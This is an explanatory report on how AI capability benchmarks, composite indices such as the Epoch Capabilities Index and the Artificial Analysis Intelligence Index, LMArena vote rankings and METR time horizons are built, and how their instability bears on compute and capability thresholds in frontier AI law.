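# How AI capability scores and leaderboards influence legal thresholds and public views of risk

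## Benchmarks, leaderboards and legal thresholds

Developers and outside testers rely largely on tests to find out what an AI model can do. The public sees the results as percentages, rankings and, increasingly, a single score per model that combines many tests. Governments have begun to write rules that apply only to the most advanced models, often called frontier models, and these rules need a way to identify them. Most frontier AI statutes now use the amount of computation that went into training. Capability scores influence these laws less directly.

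### From test results to one number

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. MMLU, for example, is a long multiple-choice exam on school and university subjects, and a model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly. A composite index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one number. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by a benchmark, an index or users' votes.

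Take an invented model called Larch, which has sat four tests, and an invented rival called Birch, whose developer has published only three results.

| | General knowledge | Graduate-level science | Software repair | Research mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larch | 90% | 70% | 50% | 10% |
| Birch | 88% | 66% | 47% | not reported |

Any one column could serve as a leaderboard, and Larch would lead all four. The simplest composite index is a plain average. Larch averages 55 over all four tests and Birch averages 67 over its three, so an index that ignores this difference puts Birch twelve points ahead, even though Larch beat it on every test they share. Averaging only the three shared tests puts Larch ahead, 70 to 67, but discards the mathematics result.

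Gaps like Birch's are normal. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, gathered 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A full set would have 6,802 scores, so about four in five were missing, even after the researchers dropped every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. One reason is that developers stop reporting tests that have become too easy for their models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported MMLU score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, although MMLU is among the tests on which Indian models do best. The paper cautions that developers may also leave out a test because of its cost or because the result would make their model look bad.

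Researchers call an outgrown test saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation as the point when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone has observed on that test. If the best models cluster at a low score, the researchers call this stagnation instead, because a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. Tests can also fail by being too hard. Ho and colleagues point out that the original GPT and the much stronger GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. A collection of tests ranging from easy to hard can track progress for longer than any single test, which is the other main reason for combining them.

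Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark by the gap's standard error, the size of difference that chance alone typically produces. They converted this ratio, R, into a saturation index, S = exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which they label high or very high saturation. The share at that level was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those older than five years, but the trend with age was not statistically significant.

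That count of 29 depends heavily on one technical choice. A standard error shrinks as a test gets longer, and the researchers calculated it with the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that a few enormous tests would not dominate. Suppose the top five models score between 90% and 92% on a test of 1,000 questions. With the square root, S is about 0.93 (very high saturation), but with the full 1,000 it is about 0.09 (low). When the researchers made this comparison across their whole sample, the order of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same one of five bands. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring band. The study is therefore good evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but weaker evidence that "nearly half" are saturated.

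Its findings on remedies are still useful. Longer tests and tests put together by experts held up better. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few for a firm conclusion about secrecy.

### What a legal threshold does

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the design problem of regulation as deciding which entities must comply with which obligations. A threshold does this by placing additional duties on developers whose models fall above it. Most risks rise smoothly, as the report acknowledges, so any threshold will treat some nearly identical models differently.

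Lawmakers accept this because vagueness is worse. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes what would happen if a statute regulated "frontier models" without defining the term. Some companies would do more than the law required out of caution, others would break it unintentionally, and the public would be harmed by weaker compliance and more litigation. Lawmakers therefore want something measurable, so that a company and its regulator reach the same answer. The company also needs to be able to predict that answer before it pays to train a model. The measure must be hard to game as well, because a company may save a lot of money by staying under the threshold.

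Danger itself meets none of these demands well, so laws usually rely on a proxy, which is a quantity measured in place of the one people care about. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains that cutoffs based on computing power, revenue or spending are imperfect but popular because officials can administer and explain them and companies can anticipate them.

The favoured metric for legal thresholds is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually counted in FLOP (one FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argued that it was the most suitable metric available for a first sorting of models. Developers can calculate it easily and estimate it before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without learning trade secrets. A developer who uses less compute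 to stay under a threshold will generally get a weaker model. Compute also rises with spending, so a threshold keeps small firms out of scope.

Some of those advantages are still theoretical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compared three jurisdictions and found that all of them rely on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of verifying them. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a list of four ways to reach frontier capability while staying below a compute cutoff. A developer can fine-tune an existing smaller model, reuse components of other models, expand an existing model, or let the finished model do more computation each time it answers. None of the compute regimes the paper surveys attaches any duty to this last kind of computation.

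Changes in training have also made the proxy less reliable. Developers build a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of data, which Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes as training a compressor. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text or code it has not seen, so lower is better. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for successful outputs. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches the model, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

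Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning at the time usually took only about 1% as much. Such a count can miss capability gained after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near-doubling in the growth rate of the best ECI score to April 2024, roughly when the leading labs turned to reinforcement learning. The timing is consistent with reinforcement learning having caused the faster growth, but does not prove it.

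Compute remains an imperfect proxy even when both stages are counted, because training methods keep getting more efficient. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a December 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN highlighted Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models it had released that year took no more than 10^26 operations to train, including reinforcement learning. A 2023 US executive order had used that figure as its cutoff. backslashN considered the disclosure bad news for any agreement that depends on verifying compute. A commenter replied that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more.

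Legal thresholds use compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. The *Legal Considerations* paper warns that such layered proxies are especially likely to drift from their purpose, and cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. As a precedent, it describes US export controls in the 1990s, which defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. The unit itself eventually became outdated, and for several years the controls had little or no effect.

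### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A compute threshold is a cutoff based on the amount of training compute, such as the 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act. A capability threshold is a cutoff based on what a model can do or how it scores on tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A risk threshold sets how much harm, at what likelihood, is too much.

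Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

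In principle, a risk threshold suits regulators best because it refers directly to harm and allows the same limit for cyberattacks as for biological weapons. But risk is hard to estimate for AI, which lacks aviation's long records and well-understood ways of failing. A company that must stay under a risk limit also has a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose using compute as an initial filter to pick out models for a closer look, capability tests to determine when extra safeguards are necessary, and risk estimates to help set the capability thresholds.

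Capability thresholds have their own weaknesses. Nobody can fully measure a model's abilities until it exists, so a capability test comes too late to govern the training run that produced it. How much harm a model causes also depends on more than its abilities, including who has access to it, how many of those people intend harm and how well society has prepared.

A capability threshold can be based on one dangerous skill, as in the pathogen example, or on general ability, as with Larch's average of 55. The difference matters whenever someone proposes a composite index as a threshold, because nobody could tell from Larch's average what the model knows about pathogens.

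### Four routes from a score to a consequence

Lawmakers can give a score the most force by writing it into a rule. California came close with SB 1047, a bill on frontier models. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to match a 2024 model of that size on "benchmarks commonly used to quantify the general performance" of leading systems. The drafters wanted to cover later models that reached the same level with less compute. They named no particular benchmark or score, which would have left the clause open to dispute. Legislators later removed this clause, which had broadened the bill, and added a cost test of $100 million to narrow it. The governor vetoed the final version.

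Officials can also treat a high score as evidence for regulating a model more strictly, without being bound by it. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can designate a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk, which brings extra safety duties. An annex to the Act lists seven criteria for the Commission to consider, including benchmark performance, the number of parameters, the training data and the number of users.

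Companies write capability thresholds into their own safety policies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define capability levels that require stronger security and deployment controls, while regulators have used training compute as a proxy. The Frontier Model Forum found that capability thresholds are the most common type in these policies. Such commitments can change what a company does with a model, but the company writes them and can revise them.

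Finally, a score can shape what officials and the public believe even when no rule or policy uses it. Akhtar and colleagues write that benchmark scores increasingly influence public discourse, investment and policy decisions, and that scores from saturated tests can mislead people about how much models differ. They say this to explain why their work matters; their study measured benchmarks and did not survey opinions. This influence is hard to trace, but it can still affect the law, since legislators read the same news as the public.

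A trigger is a measured condition that brings a duty, review or safeguard into force. If a statute names a score, that score is a legal trigger. A score is a "de facto trigger" if officials regularly open a review when a model reaches it, although no rule requires them to. A test result is also a de facto trigger if a company's policy responds to it with new safeguards that no law requires. The term does not fit a single Commission decision in which a benchmark result was one of seven considerations. A leaderboard result that alarms a few legislators is not a trigger of any kind, even if a bill follows a year later.

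## Scores built from weighted averages and from votes

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, published by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, is a weighted average, so some tests count more than others. According to VentureBeat, developers and business buyers closely watch the company's rankings. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models using votes from people who compare two answers and pick the one they prefer. Under either method, a model's score can change even if the model stays the same.

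### What goes into the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, using the same prompts and settings policy for every model. Version 5.0.1 of the index, from November 2026, has nine tests in four categories, and each category makes up 25% of the score.

| Category | Test | Weight | Task | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | 91 office tasks within long business projects | Checklists plus comparisons with other models' work |
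| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 workflows in simulated business software | Share of objectives met; zero for breaking a guardrail |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 questions on long professional documents | Credit only if every criterion passes |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 changes to real open-source software | Tests and a checklist; zero for any serious fault |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 jobs through a computer's command line | Credit only if every check passes |
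| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 70 research workflows | Credit only if every check passes |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 40 research-level physics problems | Share of correct answers |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | 3,000 factual questions | 10% for accuracy, 5% for avoiding false answers |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 expert-level questions | Share of correct answers |

In early December, Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* page already listed version 5.0.2 of the index, still with nine tests. The index mainly tests English-language text abilities, and the company reports multilingual and visual abilities separately.

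The result is a number between 0 and 100. Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of model designs, calculated category scores for Mistral Large 4 of 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in the general category. Their plain average is 26.05, and the official total is 26.0. The two figures are not always this close, because Artificial Analysis freezes one component of the total when it adds a model to the index.

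That component is the AA-Briefcase result, which starts as an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players by their wins and losses. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000 to get a value between 0 and 1. A gain of 100 Elo points therefore adds five percentage points to the AA-Briefcase result and, because that result has a weight of 15%, 0.75 points to the index.

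Marking rules also affect the total. When Artificial Analysis introduced AutomationBench-AA, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% on it, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. The model met every objective without breaking a guardrail on only 41.6% of tasks. If Artificial Analysis had used the stricter figure, the model's overall index score would have been about 1.3 points lower, even though the test carries just 5% of the weight.

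Other AI models do much of the grading. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis uses panels of three judge models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce the bias a judge may have towards its own model family. Changing the judges can shift scores by itself. In August 2026, the company moved three tests to a newer grading model and updated a fourth (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

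### How the weights can change the order

Suppose an invented rival, Alder, matches Mistral Large 4 in knowledge work and general ability, but is weaker at coding and stronger at science.

| | Coding | Science | Total with equal weights | Total with coding at 15%, science at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 18.9 | 13.0 | 26.05 | 25.46 |
| Alder | 15.0 | 16.0 | 25.83 | 25.93 |

With equal weights, Mistral's model leads. If ten percentage points of weight move from coding to science, Alder leads, although neither model's answers have changed. A shift of just over three points would tie them.

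Artificial Analysis has made shifts of that size. Coding and science have had the same weight as each other since version 4.0, but the general category's weight fell from 25% to 18% in June 2026, rose to 30% in September and returned to 25% in October. Artificial Analysis also moved tests between categories, so the "general" category did not cover the same abilities throughout.

The right share for coding depends on what the reader wants to know, so no experiment could establish that it should be a quarter of the total. A software company choosing a model might want far more weight on coding, and an official worried about biological weapons would probably want a different set of tests.

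### Rebasing

Rebasing is a change in an index's tests, weights or scale that changes the scores of unchanged models. The Intelligence Index has been rebased several times in 2026 alone. The Decoder reported that the top scores fell from 73 to about 50 when version 4.0 came out in January. GPT-5.2 was first or tied for first both times, so the models had not become worse.

Scores on the index fell because the new tests were harder. According to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, GPT-5.2 scored about 97% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition that Artificial Analysis removed from the index. It scored 11.6% on CritPt, a physics test added in the same revision. If each test had a weight of 10%, replacing AIME 2025 with CritPt would lower the model's index score by about 8.5 points.

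A publisher can get a similar effect by removing questions from a test it keeps. For version 5.0, Artificial Analysis dropped 30 of CritPt's 70 problems because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and half of the other 40 would score 71% on the full set but 50% on the reduced set.

Version 4.1, in June 2026, lowered scores by less at the top of the table. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced new scores of 56 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 55 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The announcement did not list the old scores, but two outside copies of the leaderboard did. lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026) showed 61 and 60 on 31 May, and MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) showed 61.4 and 60.2 on 7 June. Both models lost about five points.

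Others lost much more, as a comparison of the MEO Advisors copy with the June announcement shows.

| Model | 7 June (v4.0) | 16 June (v4.1) | Approximate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | −5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.2 | 46 | −11 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | −11 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | −12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | −8 |

This is a bigger problem than a uniform drop, which anyone using the old scale could correct by subtracting the same amount from every score. No single correction works here. MiMo-V2.5-Pro was two points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro in the old table and two points behind it in the new one, assuming the outside copy used the same settings for both.

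Rebasing can also change the scores against which later progress is measured. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (July 2026) reported that six labs had a model above 50, "up from two in early June". The count of two is correct on the version 4.1 scale, but the leaderboard on 7 June showed at least eight labs above 50. The company presented the change as an opening-up of the frontier, while someone comparing the numbers published at the time would have seen the count fall from at least eight to six.

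### A law for models scoring 60 or more

Imagine a statute, passed in late 2025, that placed safety duties on "any model scoring 60 or more on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index". With the top score at 73, the drafters would have expected the threshold to cover the strongest models and to catch more of them each year. This is what would have happened in 2026:

| Date | Version | Models known to be at 60 or more |
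|---|---|---|
| January | 4.0 | None; the top score was about 50 |
| 7 June | 4.0 | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 |
| 16 June | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5 |
| 3 September | 4.1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5, Muse Spark 1.3, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra |
| 9 September | 4.3 | None; the top score was 53 |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 would have stopped being regulated in mid-June, although neither model had changed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 in July and 61 by early September, so it would have become regulated weeks after its release. The August change of graders may explain most of that gain.

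GPT-6 Astra has received three different scores, all for its highest effort setting. Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) quoted the company's score of 61 on the model's release day, 3 September. Six days later, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gave it 53. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page gives it 57 on version 5.0's tests.

Lawmakers could avoid this by naming a version, for example "60 or more on version 4.1". The threshold would then have a fixed meaning, but somebody would have to keep running an outdated exam on every new model, and the exam would gradually become worse at distinguishing between them. Even a named version might change. While version 4.0 was in use, Artificial Analysis had to replace the AI graders for two tests because the developers had withdrawn the old graders.

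The statute could also let a regulator reset the threshold after each rebasing. That would keep the law current, but the regulator would have to decide how far to move the threshold. Lowering it by five points in June would have kept Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 covered, but would not have preserved the old gap between them and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Statistical models such as the one behind the ECI reduce this problem by trying to place old and new tests on a common scale.

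### Who chooses, and why they keep changing the tests

Artificial Analysis, which chooses the tests and sets the weights, is a private company with customers and investors in the industry it measures. Artificial Analysis (2025) advertised subscriptions from $3,000 a quarter with an invitation to join "the world's leading AI labs and enterprises". Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who founded DeepLearning.AI, has invested in the company, according to a disclosure in the DeepLearning.AI article. Neither fact is evidence that the scores are biased, and the company publishes its weights and much of its method. But if scores triggered legal duties, its customers would have far more at stake in its choices.

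The company revises the index mainly because tests become saturated. For this reason, it removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, in June and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in September.

Another reason is gaming. Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40% in version 4.2, so that developers would have less opportunity to prepare for them. Version 4.3 raised the share to 45%. In version 5.0.1, the tests that Artificial Analysis marks as private on its *AI Model Evaluations* page carry 50% of the weight, or 60% if CritPt still counts as it did before. The drawback is that outsiders cannot check the questions for themselves.

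The company has also moved towards longer tasks, in which a model uses software and produces finished files, to make the tests more like paid work. This makes sense for its customers, who want to know which model to buy this month, but a score used in a legal threshold has to keep the same meaning from year to year.

Even a well-justified revision of an index helps some models and hurts others. Artificial Analysis announced version 4.2 of its index one day after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. On the old version, Astra scored the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. Version 4.2 cut the weight of GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, from 20% to 10% and added AA-Briefcase at 15%. Astra did worse than Sol on GDPval-AA but better on AA-Briefcase. On the new version, Astra scored four points above Sol, and after version 4.3 it tied with Claude Fable 5.1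 for first place.

The company said it had worked on these changes for months but held them back to keep the index stable during major launches. That is plausible, and GPQA Diamond had stopped being useful. But when new models arrive every few weeks, almost any revision date will favor one developer over another. If legal duties depended on the index, the disadvantaged developer would have good reason to sue.

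### Rankings built from votes

On LMArena, a visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Visitors bring their own questions, so the test does not run out of new material, and it needs no answer key because visitors judge the answers themselves.

To turn votes into scores, LMArena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives every entrant a strength and finds the set of strengths that best fits all the votes. LMArena then reports the strengths on the scale familiar from Elo ratings in chess. If model A's score is d points higher than model B's, the expected share of votes for A is

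P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A 100-point lead gives an expected share of wins of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%, counting a tie as half a win. A 400-point lead raises this to 91%, but a 10-point lead gives only 51.4%, so two models several places apart on a crowded leaderboard can be almost indistinguishable in use.

This formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 500 points to every model's score would not change any prediction, so the publisher has to choose a reference point for the scale. Artificial Analysis has to do the same for GDPval-AA, which also relies on paired comparisons. In June 2026 it set the performance of human experts at 1,000. A few months later it switched to setting one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600. The ratings shifted, but the order of the models stayed largely the same. A law that mentioned "a rating of 1,500" would have no clear meaning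 unless it also specified the reference point.

New entrants can also change the gap between two existing models. Suppose Larch gets 64% of the votes against Birch, which puts it 100 points ahead. Then Cedar joins the leaderboard and gets 64% against Larch but only 50% against Birch. No set of scores can match all three results, because a model that scores above Larch should beat Birch by an even wider margin. If each pair has the same number of votes, the Bradley-Terry model's best fit puts Cedar first, Larch about 33 points behind it, and Birch another 33 points behind Larch. Larch's lead over Birch has shrunk from 100 points to about 33, even though the votes between them are the same.

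LMArena's visitors cast a single vote for the answer they prefer, and they may prefer it because it is correct, but also because it is long, friendly or neatly laid out. Unusually, AA-Briefcase has its judges, which are AI models, compare the quality of the analysis and the quality of the presentation in separate rounds. GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in analysis but fell behind it in presentation, where the older model still led the whole field. If the judges had cast a single vote for the better piece of work, the winner would have depended on how much weight the judges gave to presentation.

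In August 2024, LMArena's researchers tried to correct for this by adding the length of an answer and its use of headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula then estimates how many votes a model would win against an answer with the same length and formatting. Of these features, length had the largest effect. After the correction, the small model GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose, which suggests that presentation had partly determined the original order.

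The correction is only approximate. Some answers are longer because they contain more useful information, and adjusting for their length takes away credit the model deserved. Tone and flattery are harder to count than headings. Developers can also learn what voters like, for instance by testing unreleased versions on the site. No correction for style can help when voters cannot judge the content. Someone who asks for a mathematical proof and cannot follow it may well vote for the one that sounds more confident.

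## Scores estimated by statistical models

Item response theory (IRT) is a statistical method from educational testing that estimates pupils' ability and exams' difficulty together, on one scale, so that pupils who sat different exams can be compared. Epoch AI applies it to AI models in the ECI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses a closely related method to express a model's ability as a length of time. Unlike Artificial Analysis, neither organisation sets weights by hand. Both have to assume that one number can represent a model's ability. This assumption is false to some degree, and much of the dispute over these scores is about how inaccurate it is.

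### How the ECI works

Epoch's formula predicts the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has one number for capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI, and each benchmark has two, difficulty and slope. Capability and difficulty are on the same scale, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50% on it. The slope sets how quickly the expected score rises as capability increases past that point. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle and nearly flat close to 0% and 100%.

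Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

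The last row follows from the formula. For an expected score of 80%, the slope times the gap between capability and difficulty must equal 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. For 20%, it must equal −1.39. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% therefore requires a capability increase of 2.77 divided by the slope, or about 35 points for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI.

A steep test like ARC-AGI separates models well when their capability is close to the test's difficulty, but barely separates models far above or below it. By the same formula, models with capability scores of 170 and 180 should both score above 99% on ARC-AGI, but 88% and 94% on WeirdML.

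Researchers observe only the scores and have to estimate capability, difficulty and slope from them. A score of 80% could mean a strong model or an easy test, but results from models that have taken several tests make it possible to tell which. Suppose there are three models, Ash, Elm and Oak, and two tests that, for simplicity, both have a slope of 0.1. Elm scores 80% on the older test and 20% on the newer one, which puts the older test's difficulty about 14 points below Elm's capability and the newer test's about 14 points above it. Ash takes only the older test and scores 50%, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. Oak takes only the newer test and also scores 50%, so its capability equals the newer test's difficulty. Oak's estimated capability is therefore about 28 points higher than Ash's, even though they got the same score and took different tests.

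The comparison in this example depends entirely on Elm, so an error in Elm's scores, for instance from leaked questions, would change the gap between the other two. Real data have many such links. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, choosing the values that together best fit the scores. It does not use release dates, developers or training compute. The current index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

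The fit also determines how much each test counts. Suppose a model scores ten percentage points too high by luck, near the middle of a test's range. That error alone would raise its estimated capability by about five ECI points on WeirdML and about two on ARC-AGI. If the two tests are equally noisy, the fit rightly gives more weight to ARC-AGI, where scores rise more steeply with capability. Epoch still chooses the benchmarks, though, and a collection with many coding tests will favour models that are good at coding.

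### Who gets a score, and how certain it is

A model gets an ECI score only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9 on a normalised 0-to-1 scale. Scores outside that range give little information about a model's capability, because models of very different capability could get them. For a model that qualifies, the ECI uses all its scores, including the extreme ones. Birch, the invented model whose developer published only three results, would have no ECI score.

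Very strong models can fail the same rule for the opposite reason. A model that scores above 0.9 on almost every test cannot meet it until somebody writes harder tests and runs them. This delay makes the index less useful for identifying the most advanced models.

Epoch originally estimated a single best value for each unknown. It now uses a Bayesian model, which calculates how probable different values are given the scores. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as a reason for the change. The published ECI is now the average of the plausible values for an AI model, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those values. If the formula is right, there is a 90% probability that the AI model's capability lies inside the interval.

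Epoch's interval accounts for luck in individual scores. For example, if scores on a benchmark typically vary by 10 percentage points around an expected score of 50%, then in Epoch's statistical model they vary by 6 points around an expected score of 90%. The interval also allows for some benchmarks being noisier than others. It does not account for how poorly one number describes an AI model, or for the other benchmarks Epoch could reasonably have picked.

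As with LMArena's ratings, only the differences between the numbers affect the predictions. The size of a point is also arbitrary, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch therefore fixes two models as reference points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two have no intervals, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

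A reference model's name can correspond to more than one score. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in an early fit that Epoch AI published, the June 2024 version scored exactly 130 and the October version scored 133.6. Scores also vary with effort settings. In the same fit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.1 without extended thinking and 142.5 with it.

Epoch fits everything jointly, so new data about some models can change the scores of others. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* warns that values may shift slightly for models whose own results have not changed, and that the organisation may revisit the two reference points. OpenAI's o3, at high effort, scored 144.3 in the early fit, which covered 147 models. Ho and colleagues used 179 models and a different scale, and their result for o3 converts to about 146 ECI points. A legal threshold of 145 would therefore have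 covered o3 under the second fit but not the first.

The ECI gives a hard new benchmark a high difficulty estimate, so these shifts do not come from replacing easy tests with hard ones, as the drops in the Artificial Analysis index do. But ECI scores still depend on the data used to estimate them, which is also why Anthropic's internal version, the AECI, is not comparable with Epoch's.

### METR's time horizon

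An ECI score of 150 is hard to interpret for someone who has never used GPT-5. METR's time horizon is easier to understand. It is the time a human needs to complete tasks on which a model has a 50% success rate.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR arrived at the figure for its earlier set of 228 tasks, nearly all related to software. METR recruited software engineers and timed their attempts, typically about four per task, then combined the times of the successful attempts into one "human time" for the task. For 29% of the tasks, it could not get a valid measurement and used an expert's value instead. Each AI model then tried each task several times, working alone, and an automatic scorer marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

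METR then fitted a curve for each model, in which p is the model's chance of success:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(human time)

Here a reflects the model's ability, and b is how much the model's chances of success fall each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2 to the power a/b. This is item response theory, except that it measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes people.

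GPT-4's horizon is about four minutes. METR ignores how long the AI itself takes, so a ten-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for ten hours. A model with that horizon also fails half of ten-hour jobs, so it cannot be relied on for them. If b is 0.6, for example, a model with a four-hour horizon at 50% success has a horizon of about 48 minutes at 80%.

METR's latest figures appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The update also includes a second measure, the MCI, which is modelled separately, so an MCI value is not equivalent to a time horizon.

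METR also tested models on tasks that require judgment, and they did worse on some of them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 27-hour horizon on tasks with checkable answers therefore cannot be applied to a researcher's whole job.

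*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current doubling rate, a factor of 2.3 equals about four months of progress. An error of that size would matter little to someone following the trend, but it would matter a great deal to a company whose model is near a legal limit of, say, 20 hours.

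Choices in the analysis affect scores more when fewer tasks are hard enough to challenge the models. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. METR also skips some model releases because its capacity is limited, according to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

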